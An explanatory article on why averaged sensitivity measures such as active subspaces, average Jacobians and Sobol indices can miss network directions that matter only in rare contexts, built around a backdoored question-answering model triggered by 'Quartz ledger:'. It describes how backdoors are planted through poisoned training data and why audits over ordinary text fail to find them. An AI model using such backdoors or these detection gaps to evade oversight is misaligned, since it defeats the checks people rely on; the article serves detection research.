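# Can sensitivity averaged over ordinary text reveal directions that matter only in rare contexts?

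## What it means to average a network's sensitivity

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Engineers use it to find which of a simulation's parameters matter. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use closely related methods to find which of a network's internal signals matter. Both groups usually average the sensitivity over many typical inputs. Such an average could miss a signal that matters a great deal, but only on inputs that rarely occur.

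*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that makes a good test case. The experimenters trained it to answer simple questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, and to give the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user, right or wrong. The model gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, the same as it would without the tampering. But when the phrase comes before the question about Peru and the user suggests Quito, the model answers Quito. Someone testing the model could find the phrase only by guessing it.

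Suppose a researcher works out which internal signals this model's answers depend on by averaging over a large body of ordinary text in which "Quartz ledger:" never occurs. Whether the signal that carries the phrase shows up depends on what the researcher averages and over which inputs.

### Directions, gradients and Jacobians

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns this vector into a score for every possible next token. The vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate may not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for meaningful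 directions instead. A direction is a unit vector in this space, and an activation vector can have a larger or smaller component along it. In the backdoored model, one direction might represent whether the phrase has appeared.

A function of two variables is enough to show what sensitivity along a direction means. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂.

Its gradient is the pair of slopes (1 + 2x₂, 2x₁). At the point (0.5, 1) the gradient is (3, 1), so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises f by 0.03. At (0.5, −1) it is (−1, 1), and the same increase in x₁ lowers f by 0.01. The size and sign of x₁'s effect therefore depend on x₂, much as the effect of one word on a model's answer can depend on the surrounding text. The slope along any other direction v is the dot product of the gradient with v. A function with several outputs has a gradient for each, and the Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are these gradients.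 Gradients and Jacobians are first-order quantities, which means they describe very small changes around one particular input and can give badly wrong predictions for large ones.

### Three summaries of one function

Averaging combines these local slopes into a description of the whole function. Several ways of averaging exist, and they give different results even on small examples.

Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active Subspace Methods in Theory and Practice*, started from a weakness of the older methods, which rank the inputs one coordinate at a time. Their example is exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). A standard variance analysis puts about 82% of the variation down to x₁ and 15% to x₂, which is correct but misses the main fact: the function changes only along the direction (0.7, 0.3) and is flat at right angles to it. To find such directions they use the matrix

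C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ],

where E means the average over inputs and ∇f ∇fᵀ is the outer product, a matrix whose entries are the products of pairs of slopes. This is the squared-gradient average. For any unit vector v, the number vᵀCv equals the mean squared slope of f along v. The first eigenvector of C is therefore the direction with the largest mean squared slope, the second is the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on; each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its own eigenvector. The active subspace is the span of the leading eigenvectors. Machine-learning researchers know the same matrix as the average gradient outer product.

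The signed average, E[∇f], leaves out the squaring. For a function with many outputs, it becomes an average Jacobian. Slopes of opposite sign cancel in this average but not in C.

Sobol indices, introduced by the mathematician Ilya Sobol', split the variance of a function's output among its inputs without using gradients. The first-order index of an input is the share of variance it accounts for alone, Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f). The total index also includes all of the input's interactions with other inputs. It equals the average variance that remains when all the other inputs are fixed, divided by Var(f). The usual decomposition assumes independent inputs, which is much more realistic for a list of engineering parameters than for the coordinates of a residual stream.

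Let x₁ and x₂ vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, so each has mean 0 and mean square 1/3. For f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, the off-diagonal entries of C are zero, so its eigenvectors are the two axes. The term x₁ contributes 1/3 to the variance of f and the product term contributes 4/9, for a total of 7/9.

| Input | Signed average | Squared-gradient average | First-order Sobol index | Total Sobol index |
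|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 7/3 | 3/7 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 4/7 |

Someone who had only the signed average and the first-order index would discard x₂, although x₂ determines whether x₁ pushes the output up or down. Raising x₂ raises f half the time and lowers it the other half, so the effects cancel in the average. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014), a survey, describes how users of an older screening method switched from averaging slopes to averaging their absolute values for this reason. Squaring also prevents the cancellation, but C then no longer contains the sign. Anyone who wants to predict which way an activation will push the output therefore needs the signed average. The Jacobian lens, an interpretability tool that translates activations into words, is built on a signed average.

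Averaging can also produce a direction that no unit in the network reads. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, work through f = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), a network with two hidden units. Each unit passes its input on when the input is positive and blocks it otherwise. If all four combinations of signs are equally likely, the gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), each a quarter of the time. C then has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/4 off it, and its leading eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, which is not the direction that either unit reads. The signed average is (1/2, 1/2), which is not the network's gradient at any input. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make the same point about real language models, where an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it.

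### Estimating C from samples

For a large model no one can work out C exactly. The standard procedure is Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces the exact average with an average over random draws:

1. Choose a single number f to study, such as the log-probability that the model gives to the answer "Lima", and a distribution of inputs.
2. Draw M inputs independently from that distribution.
3. Compute the gradient at each one. Backpropagation yields all the slopes for a few times the cost of running the model once; without it, a researcher has to nudge each of the m inputs separately, at m + 1 runs per gradient.
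4. Average the outer products to get the estimate Ĉ = (1/M) Σ ∇fⱼ ∇fⱼᵀ.
5. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Ĉ. A singular value decomposition of the matrix of gradients, each divided by √M, gives the same result.
6. Look for a large gap in the list of eigenvalues and keep the eigenvectors above it.
7. Resample the M gradients with replacement many times and repeat the calculation, to see how far the eigenvalues and the subspace move.

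The gap matters because of an error bound that Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, quote from earlier work: the error in the estimated subspace is at most proportional to 1/(λₙ − λₙ₊₁), where λₙ is the last eigenvalue kept and λₙ₊₁ the first one dropped. With no gap there is nothing to find. For (x₁² + x₂²)/2 on the same square, both eigenvalues are 1/3, and every direction is as good as every other. (The signed average of that function is zero in both coordinates, which would suggest that nothing matters.)

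Resampling is a sensible check on noise, but it only reuses gradients the researcher already has. If none of the M inputs contained "Quartz ledger:", the resampled estimates will be consistent with one another, but they will all lack whatever gradient the phrase produces. Constantine, Dow and Wang warned from the start that sampled gradients may fail to reveal the true directions when a function varies only in a small part of its domain.

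The method reached neural networks in 2019 with *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues. Using the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, they computed C for the loss of VGG-19, an image classifier, as a function of the activations at an inner layer. Layers with thousands of neurons needed only dozens of eigenvectors to cover 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues. They then replaced the later layers with a small polynomial model on those few directions, and in their experiments cut the number of parameters by a factor of up to 24.

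Cui and colleagues also distinguished their method from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. On the unit square, for example, f = x₁ − x₂ − 1 does not change along the first principal component. Their 95% rule is more doubtful. The developers of active subspaces had already argued that such cut-offs, borrowed from principal component analysis, are poorly justified here, and that the gap is the better guide. The rule also leaves out 5% of an average over ordinary photographs, and a direction that the network uses only on very unusual photographs could fall entirely within that 5%.

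### An average over which inputs?

Each of these summaries depends on how the inputs are weighted as well as on the model. Constantine, Zaharatos and Campanelli (2014), in *Discovering an Active Subspace in a Single-Diode Solar Cell Model*, state that a different weighting gives different eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Constantine and Diaz treat the ranges of the inputs as part of the model's definition. In one of their test cases, a piston with seven parameters, ambient temperature scores close to zero on all five measures they compare. Much of the reason is that they vary the temperature only from 290 to 296 kelvin, while the piston's surface area varies fourfold.

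The two-variable function shows how much the two measures can disagree. If f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and x₁ still ranges from −1 to 1, but x₂ ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1, the squared-gradient average for x₁ falls from 7/3 to about 1.01. The average for x₂ stays at 4/3, so x₂ becomes the leading direction of C, even though its total Sobol index drops from 57% to about 1.3%. The measures disagree because a gradient is a rate of change per unit of input, regardless of how far the input varies, whereas a Sobol index counts only variation that occurs. Engineers usually avoid this problem by rescaling every input to the same range. The residual stream has no agreed ranges to rescale by, and how much an activation moves along each direction depends on the text.

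Theorems collected by Kucherenko and Iooss imply that if an input is uniform over an interval of width w, its total Sobol index is at most (w²/π²) times its mean squared slope, divided by the variance of f. For the narrowed x₂, this bound is 1.6%, close to the true 1.3%. An input with a small enough mean squared slope therefore contributes little variance, and engineers rely on this when they freeze unimportant parameters. A large mean squared slope does not guarantee a large contribution, and for strongly non-linear models, ranking inputs by mean squared slope can give a very different order from ranking them by total Sobol index.

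Even the guarantee applies only to the average error. An error of 100 that occurs on one input in a million adds just 0.01 to the mean squared error. An engineer who wants to approximate a simulation with less computation can often accept that, but someone looking for a hidden behaviour may need to find that one input.

For a language model, the input distribution is a collection of text called the fitting corpus. For the same network, averaging over encyclopedia articles can give a different matrix than averaging over Python code.

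### Fitting a map and reading with it

An engineer who finds an active subspace normally uses it over the same range of inputs that they used to find it. In interpretability, the text used to compute an average is often quite different from the text people later apply it to, and the two are easy to confuse.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), for example, fitted the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by averaging Jacobians over one thousand prompts that resembled pretraining data, the broad mix of text a model first learns from. This gave them one matrix per layer. They then used these matrices to read activations from many other kinds of prompts, including code with a bug, a raw protein sequence and search results that contained a hidden malicious instruction. The matrices stayed the same throughout the reading, whatever the prompt contained.

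A rare phrase can be absent from the fitting corpus, from the inputs being read, or from both. If it is absent from the fitting corpus, the map includes none of the model's responses to it. The map may still be useful on a triggered input, provided the model represents what it is doing there along directions that ordinary text also uses. If the phrase is absent from the inputs being read, the activations may contain no trace of it, and then even a perfect map can't reveal it. An auditor who examines the "Quartz ledger:" model before release, without knowing the phrase, has both problems. A monitor that runs while people use the model has only the first, because an attacker who wants the wrong answers has to type the phrase.

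Ostrow and colleagues tested the directions of the lens on held-out text, measuring how strongly and how consistently the model responds to them. Testing a map this way is good practice because it guards against accidents of the sample, but it does not show whether the map misses directions that matter only in rare contexts. A phrase that is missing from one half of a corpus because it is rare will probably be missing from the other half as well.

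### Rare contexts, triggers and backdoors

A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the usual method. The attacker picks a trigger t and a rule g for inserting it into an input x, then trains the model on a mix of normal input-answer pairs and poisoned pairs, in which the modified input g(x, t) is paired with an answer the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs it gets right. A useful attack needs a high success rate and no drop in clean accuracy, because the model's owner would notice a drop.

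The trigger need not be an odd phrase. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting poisoned models, includes one model that responds to a statement that the year is 2027 and another that responds to any prompt written in Gen-Z slang. A third responds to the name Joe Biden, which never occurs in the examples used to plant the backdoor.

A rare context is any kind of input that has a small probability, p, under the fitting corpus. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" qualifies, and its p will be zero in most corpora. Joe Biden's name does not, because it is common in any large sample of news text, and a researcher who averages over such text would repeatedly trigger that backdoor without knowing it. Rare contexts can also arise without an attacker, such as when a request is in a language that the corpus barely covers. The same request would be ordinary in a corpus from the country where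 people speak that language, so a value of p is meaningful only for a stated corpus.

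## Why squared-gradient averages rank rare directions low

Suppose a fraction p of the inputs in a fitting corpus belong to a rare context and the rest are ordinary. Let C₀ be the squared-gradient average over the ordinary inputs alone, and C₁ the same average over the rare inputs alone. The average over the whole corpus is then

C = (1 − p)C₀ + pC₁.

This holds for any function and any split of the inputs, because the overall mean is always the average of the group means, weighted by group size. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Approximating Functions in Active Subspaces*, Teixeira Parente (2019) calls the words "on average" crucial for the same reason, since each slope is weighted by the probability density of the input where it occurs.

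### The eigenvalue of a rare direction

Suppose f has no slope along some direction v on any ordinary input, while on every rare input its gradient points along v and has length b. Then C₀v = 0 and C₁ = b²vvᵀ, so

Cv = pb²v.

This makes v an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue pb². The other eigenvectors are those of C₀, with their eigenvalues multiplied by 1 − p, which is close to 1. The top k eigenvectors therefore include v only if pb² exceeds the k-th largest of the other eigenvalues.

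Suppose the j-th ordinary eigenvalue is 1/j, so that the leading ordinary direction has a root-mean-square slope of 1. Suppose also that the rare context occurs once in 100,000 inputs (p = 10⁻⁵) and that b = 10, so on those inputs the function is ten times as steep along v as it typically is along the leading ordinary direction. The eigenvalue of v is then 10⁻⁵ × 10² = 0.001, which ranks it at about 1,000. To enter the top 50, v would need an eigenvalue above 1/50. That would require either p above 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one input in 5,000, with b unchanged, or b of about 45 with p unchanged.

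The rank of v depends on how quickly the ordinary eigenvalues fall. If they were 1/j² instead, v would rank 32nd, so keeping the top 50 directions would include it. The 95% rule of Cui and colleagues would still miss v, because it would keep only the top 12.

Few rare contexts are likely to be this separated from ordinary text. Suppose the rare gradient, still of length 10, lies at 45 degrees between the leading ordinary direction u and an unused direction v. The top eigenvector tilts from u towards v by only about 0.03 degrees. A researcher who keeps that eigenvector captures the part of the rare gradient along u, which has length about 7. The part along v is equally long, but its eigenvalue is only about 0.0005. How much of a rare behaviour the average captures therefore depends heavily on how much the model reuses ordinary directions to produce it.

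A direction's rank depends on its total frequency across all the contexts that use it. Suppose a thousand rare contexts each occur once in 100,000 inputs and each have a gradient of length 10. If they all use the same direction, its eigenvalue is 1, equal to that of the leading ordinary direction. If they instead use a thousand perpendicular directions, each direction's eigenvalue is only 0.001, even though one input in a hundred depends on one of them.

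### The same arithmetic for Sobol indices

Sobol indices can also rank rare inputs low, even though they do not use gradients. Take f = g(x) + 10z, where g has variance 1 and z is an independent switch that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Turning the switch on raises the output by ten times the standard deviation of g. The switch adds 100p(1 − p) to the variance, or about 0.001 when p is 10⁻⁵, so it accounts for about 0.1% of the total.

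Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, mention 5% as a possible threshold below which an engineer may treat an input as having no influence. The switch would reach 5% only if it were on for about one in 1,900 inputs.

The switch here shifts the output by the same amount every time, so its first-order and total indices are equal. The effect of the "Quartz ledger:" phrase varies, because agreeing with the user raises the probability of the correct answer when the user is right and lowers it when the user is wrong. If those effects are equally large and equally common, they cancel and the first-order index is zero. The total index includes both effects, but it is still roughly proportional to p.

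### Missing from the sample altogether

The eigenvalue of 0.001 belongs to the exact matrix C, which a researcher could compute only with unlimited data. In practice, C is estimated from M sampled inputs, which may include no rare ones. For a context with p = 10⁻⁵, the chance that 1,000 independent prompts include no example is (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99%. Gurnee and colleagues fitted the Jacobian lens on 1,000 prompts. A 95% chance of at least one example requires about 3/p prompts, which is 300,000.

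In the 1% of cases where the 1,000 prompts do include an example, they usually include only one. It contributes b²/1,000 = 0.1 to the estimate, which is a hundred times the true eigenvalue and enough to rank the direction about 10th. So the estimated eigenvalue is nearly always 0, occasionally 0.1, and never close to 0.001. Even 300,000 prompts would yield only about three examples on average, leaving the eigenvalue uncertain by more than half its size. Estimating it to within 10% takes about a hundred examples, or ten million prompts.

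Each prompt counts as one sample in these figures. If the context can occur at any token position, it has many more chances to appear in a thousand long prompts, but neighbouring positions share most of their text and so are not independent samples.

The usual advice on sample size does not account for rare contexts. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, recommend αk log(m) gradients, where k is the number of eigenvalues of interest, m is the number of inputs to the function, and α is between 2 and 10. For 50 eigenvalues and a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, that is about 830 to 4,200 gradients. A sample of that size has about a 1% to 4% chance of including a one-in-100,000 context. Constantine and Gleich caution that an unlucky user could sample gradients only from unrepresentative regions, but most samples of this size would miss a context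 this rare.

More data reduces only the sampling error. With a billion prompts, the estimated eigenvalue would be very close to 0.001, and someone keeping the top 50 directions would still drop v. Raising v's rank requires changing the weights in the average, as *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) does for rare failures in engineering simulations.

### What the error bounds assume

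Mathematicians have proved several bounds on the error of an estimated active subspace, but these don't necessarily rule out a serious omission. The two main assumptions are that the samples are independent draws from the input distribution and that the gradient's length never exceeds some fixed number L on any input.

Under these assumptions, Constantine and Gleich showed that the number of samples sufficient to estimate the k-th eigenvalue to a given relative accuracy grows with (λ₁/λₖ)², the squared ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the k-th. For v in the example, the ratio is 1,000. The bound therefore calls for a million times as many samples for v as for the leading direction. (It gives a sufficient number, which can be far more than necessary.)

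Holodnak, Ipsen and Smith (2018), in *A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces*, derived a version with every constant written out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated matrix is at most ελ₁ if the number of samples is at least

(8 / 3ε²) × (L² / λ₁) × ln(4d / δ).

Here d is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, a measure of how many directions matter. It replaces the number of inputs, which helps when a model has thousands of them. With 4,096 ordinary eigenvalues of the form 1/j, d is about 8.9. For L = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives about 175,000 samples.

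Those 175,000 samples guarantee an error of at most 0.1. But leaving v out of the estimate completely causes an error of only 0.001, so an estimate can miss v and still meet the guarantee. Lowering the error limit to 0.001 would take 1.75 billion samples.

L is also hard to choose. In the example, the rare gradients require L to be at least 10, but a researcher who has never seen one cannot know this. Someone who saw only ordinary gradients, none longer than 5, might set L to 5 and calculate that about 44,000 samples are enough. The guarantee would then not hold, and nothing in the data would show it. Constantine and Gleich acknowledge that L is often unknown in practice, and Holodnak and colleagues call their own bounds conceptual for this reason. They also point out that sampled gradients need not cluster tightly around their mean. They suggest that sampling some inputs more heavily could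 help, but they did not see how to do it efficiently.

### Why a gap does not help

Bounds on the subspace, unlike bounds on the matrix, also depend on the eigenvalue gap. Researchers traditionally cut at the largest gap because, as *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) notes, this gives the most accurate estimate. "Accurate" here means close to the true span of the top k eigenvectors, which does not contain v if v ranks below k.

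Suppose fifty ordinary eigenvalues are at least 0.1 and all the rest are at most 0.002. Because the gap is wide, a moderate sample will locate the fifty-dimensional subspace well, and resampling will show that it is stable. But v, at 0.001, falls below the gap, so the subspace excludes it. A wider gap would only make the researcher more confident in that subspace.

Other bounds limit the error from replacing f with a function of the kept directions alone. *Multifidelity Dimension Reduction via Active Subspaces* (Lam, Zahm and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for normally distributed inputs, the mean squared error is at most the sum of the dropped eigenvalues plus 2r times the error in the estimated matrix, where r is the number of directions kept. Dropping v adds 0.001 to the first term. Keeping 1,000 directions instead of 50 to include v would multiply the second term by twenty.

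Lam and colleagues save computation by taking most of their gradients from a fast approximate model and correcting them with a few from the slower full model. This is a sensible way to estimate averages, but if only the full model has the rare behaviour, that behaviour can affect the estimate only through those few gradients.

*Copula Active Subspaces II* (2026) bounds the error in an approximated probability distribution and separates the parts due to sampling, dropped directions and approximate gradients. As in the earlier bounds, the part due to dropped directions is the square root of the sum of their eigenvalues.

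### From mean squared slopes to shares of variance

Mean squared slopes are cheaper to compute than Sobol indices, which is much of their appeal to engineers. The bound given earlier for uniform inputs, which connects the two, is one case of a general inequality that Roustant and colleagues state as

Sᵢ ≤ Kᵢνᵢ / Var(f),

where Sᵢ is the total Sobol index of input i, νᵢ is its mean squared slope, and Kᵢ is a number called the Poincaré constant, which depends only on how input i is distributed. By definition, any function of that one input has a variance of at most Kᵢ times its mean squared slope. The proof fixes all the other inputs, applies this definition to f as a function of input i alone, and then averages over the other inputs. For a standard normal input the constant is 1, and for a uniform input it is the earlier w²/π², with w the width of the interval.

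(Constantine and Diaz print 1/(4π²) for the interval from −1 to 1, which cannot be right. For f(x) = x the total index is 1, but their bound would be about 0.08. The correct constant is 4/π², which gives 1.2.)

The guarantee covers an input's share of the variance, not its effect on any one occasion. If v were a standard normal input and f had variance 1, the inequality would put v's total index at no more than 0.1%. That bound would be correct, and someone screening inputs at 5% would discard v. The squared-gradient average and the total index are both averages over the same inputs, so their agreement is not independent evidence that v is harmless.

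The guarantee fails when the constant is infinite. In an example from Roustant and colleagues, an input is uniform over two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Let f be 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, with a smooth rise in between. The slope is zero everywhere the input can be, so the mean squared slope is zero. But f has a variance of 1/4, so no finite constant can make the inequality true.

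Activations might well be distributed like this, with ordinary text in one cluster, triggered text in another and almost nothing between them. A few inputs in the gap would make the constant finite, but it could still be too large to be useful. Suppose the second interval has probability 10⁻⁵ and the gap has probability 10⁻⁸. The constant is then at least 500, according to a criterion from Benjamin Muckenhoupt that Roustant and colleagues quote. For an input distributed uniformly from 0 to 3, it is 0.9. Using 0.9 for the clustered input could therefore make the upper bound several hundred times too low.

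The bounds for active subspaces have the same weakness. Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2020), in *Generalized bounds for active subspaces*, found that the original theorem had wrongly treated its Poincaré constant as depending only on the overall input distribution. The constant generally depends on how the dropped variables are distributed once the kept ones are fixed, and it can be arbitrarily large even when the inputs are independent and exponentially distributed, a much milder case than two distant clusters. They recovered a bound by accepting a weaker dependence on the dropped eigenvalues.

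*On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends the Poincaré inequality by letting the user weight slopes differently across an input's range, which can tighten the bound. The inequality still bounds the input's share of variance, which is small for an input that matters only in rare contexts.

### Localised variability and steep regions

The developers of active subspaces knew that averaging could hide something important. In *Accelerating MCMC with Active Subspaces*, Constantine, Kent and Bui-Thanh (2015) applied the method to inverse problems, which infer a model's unknown parameters from measurements. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard technique, samples parameter values in proportion to how well they fit the data and prior knowledge, but it is slow when there are many parameters. Constantine and colleagues ran MCMC only along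 the active directions and drew values along the remaining directions at random from the prior, the distribution of the parameters before seeing the data. In a test with 100 parameters and two active directions, the number of effectively independent samples for the worst-sampled parameter rose from about 600 to more than 47,000 with the same number of model runs.

They conclude that ignoring directions with small eigenvalues is reasonable on average, but warn that the estimated subspace may miss important variation if the model has "large, localized variability" in a high-dimensional space. They add that such irregular models are also difficult for most other methods.

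The warning matters more in their setting than in ordinary approximation. They averaged gradients over the prior because it is easy to draw independent samples from it. But the region that fits the data may be small and have low prior probability, and then the directions that matter there may have had almost no weight in the average. They mention averaging over the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, as an alternative that takes more computation. An interpretability researcher who averages over ordinary text and then studies a model under a rare trigger has a similar problem, and usually doesn't know which region to average over instead.

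The same paper describes the opposite error. A function that oscillates quickly can have large gradients even though its value barely changes, and the active subspace may then favour the direction of oscillation over more useful ones. The authors had not seen this in practice, but examples are easy to construct. For instance, 0.01 sin(1000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, yet its mean squared slope is about 50.

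Squared-gradient averages do not always rank rare directions low, because a small region can also dominate the average if the function is steep enough there. If the rare gradient in the earlier example had length 1,000 instead of 10, its eigenvalue would be 10 and v would rank first, ahead of every direction that ordinary inputs use. But a steep region may barely change the output. For an input uniform between 0 and 1, a function that rises by 0.01 over an interval a millionth wide and is flat elsewhere has a mean squared slope of 100 but a variance of at most 0.000025.

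Even the choice of units can produce this effect. Roustant and colleagues take the sum of two standard normal inputs, where the mean squared slope for each input is 1. They then replace each input's value with its percentile. The outputs and the Sobol indices stay the same, but the mean squared slopes become infinite, because in the extreme tails a tiny change in percentile corresponds to a large change in value.

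Resampling helps more when one or two sampled gradients dominate the estimate than when the sample misses a context entirely, because the leading eigenvector will change whenever a resample leaves those gradients out. A researcher can also sort the gradients by length and look at the inputs that produced the longest ones, which may reveal a rare context that the average would have hidden.

*The Global Active Subspace Method* (Yue and Ökten, 2023) reduces the influence of steep regions by replacing gradients with differences between distant points. The method draws two inputs independently, changes one coordinate of the first to its value in the second, and divides the change in f by the change in that coordinate. In the paper's numerical tests, this worked better than gradients for noisy or non-smooth functions. For the function with the tiny step, it would lower the score from 100 to about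 0.003.

Comparing a function's values at two separate points can also detect a switch whose gradient is zero on both sides. But Yue and Ökten draw both points from the same input distribution. If a switch is on for one input in 100,000, only about one pair in 50,000 includes both settings, so the switch still gets a very low score.

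## Directions with no gradient on ordinary text

The rare directions in the previous section had small but nonzero eigenvalues because the model responded to them on a few inputs in the corpus. A direction can also have no gradient on any ordinary input, in which case neither adding more ordinary text nor reweighting the same text will reveal it. This can happen when the direction affects the model's output through a gate, a part of the network that passes a signal only when some condition is met.

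### Before and after a gate

Take the function

f(h) = g(h) + c·ReLU(u·h − b),

where h is the residual-stream vector at some layer, u is a direction, and u·h is the component of h along it. ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The function g stands for everything else the model does, and does not depend on u·h. The last term adds nothing until u·h passes the threshold b, and from there it rises with slope c.

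Suppose u·h has a standard normal distribution on ordinary text, b is 5, c is 10, and the phrase "Quartz ledger:" raises u·h to 8, which adds 30 to the output. On ordinary text, u·h exceeds 5 on about 3 inputs in 10 million, and the slope along u is zero on all the others. The mean squared slope is therefore about 0.00003. If the other eigenvalues are 1/j, as before, and the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, u ranks last. A sample of a million ordinary inputs has a 75% chance of containing no input with a nonzero slope along u.

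The normal distribution makes the mean squared slope positive because it gives every value of u·h some probability. If u·h never exceeds 5 on ordinary text, though, the mean squared slope is exactly zero, however much text the researcher collects.

Many language models, including GPT-2, use GELU, a smoother function than ReLU. GELU has a slight slope even well below the threshold, so the mean squared slope along u is about 0.004, enough to rank u about 250th. A soft gate can therefore produce a small measurable slope along a direction that a hard gate would hide. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 removes nearly all of that slope.

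The unit's output is m = ReLU(u·h − b), which the network writes back into the residual stream along another direction for later layers to read. At that point f = g + c·m, and the slope with respect to m is 10 on every input, including those where m is zero. The mean squared slope is therefore 100, so the backdoor ranks first after the gate, although it ranked last before it.

A researcher looking for hidden behaviour therefore has a reason to compute the average at several layers, but this helps only at layers after the last gate. If a second gate requires both m and another signal, and ordinary text never produces the two together, the slope with respect to m can also be zero.

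One backdoored model shows a similar all-or-nothing response. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a trigger that makes the model change language. Copying the residual stream at one token position from a triggered run into a run without the trigger raised the score for the switched language. Copying from a run with the trigger's tokens in scrambled order had no effect at any layer, so the model treated the scrambled trigger much like no trigger. The experiment did not measure gradients and is therefore only indirect evidence of a gate.

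### Active and sensitive are different properties

On ordinary text, u·h varies all the time and the output ignores it. The unit's output m almost never varies, but the output would respond if it did. With the variance of g set to 1, the figures are:

| | Component along u, before the gate | m, after the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on ordinary text | 1 | 0.00000002 |
| Mean squared slope | 0.00003 | 100 |
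| Total Sobol index | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |

Methods that look for active directions and methods that look for sensitive ones can therefore miss directions on opposite sides of the same gate. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so it could keep u but would discard m. A squared-gradient average does the reverse, so it can register a direction that ordinary text never activates.

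Sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, also depend on directions being active. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, argue that training may lead an autoencoder to ignore directions that matter only outside its training text, because they don't help it rebuild activations. They acknowledge a possible exception, since a model might represent on every input whether that input looks ordinary, and an autoencoder could pick up that signal.

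A researcher who finds the direction of m still does not know what it is for. A high rank would show only that the model is set up to respond to something. Researchers usually interpret a direction by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and for m there may be none. Its effect on the output may not look suspicious either. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, the direction might make the model agree with the user, which many harmless directions could also do.

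### Why Sobol indices miss the gate too

A flat region can affect Sobol indices even though they depend on a function's values and not its slopes, because, like Yue and Ökten's method, they compare only points drawn from the same input distribution. The total index of a component measures how much f changes when that component of a sampled input is redrawn from its own distribution. It equals half the mean squared change, divided by the variance of f.

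For u, this change is zero unless one of the two draws exceeds 5, which happens about 6 times in 10 million. A jump from 0 to 8, like the one the trigger produces, is far less likely. The index is equally small for m, because m rarely changes. So after the gate, the squared-gradient average finds a direction that the Sobol index misses.

If u·h instead ranged uniformly from −10 to 10, its total Sobol index would be about 99%. Its mean squared slope would be 25, enough to rank first. Both measures detect the direction once the inputs cross the threshold, so the input range matters more than the choice of measure.

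Someone who does not know u would have to widen the range in every direction at once. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of the resulting vectors would be unlike anything the model produces, and its response to them might be weak evidence of how it responds to real text.

### What happens when researchers take larger steps

Researchers have tested for flat regions in real models by moving activations a measured distance and recording how the output changes. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) made some of the first of these measurements, running ten-token snippets of web text through GPT-2 small. At an early layer, they rotated the last token's activation in random directions, keeping its length fixed. They measured the effect with KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

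When a real activation was rotated, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When the rotation started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately. The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another instead. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a blend of the two prompts' activations, in 50 steps. They tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

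For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed close to the first prompt's output, changed sharply, and then settled near the second's. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. The change was nearly linear in randomly initialised models. It was also nearly linear in the smallest Qwen2 model when the prompts were nearly equivalent, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space is divided into stable regions that roughly follow differences in meaning.

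The flat stretches come from the MLP blocks, which contain the gates. A transformer alternates between attention blocks, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately through units like the one in the example. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) repeated the blending experiment in GPT-2 Large while holding the outputs of one kind of block constant. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the MLP outputs removed the flat stretches entirely.

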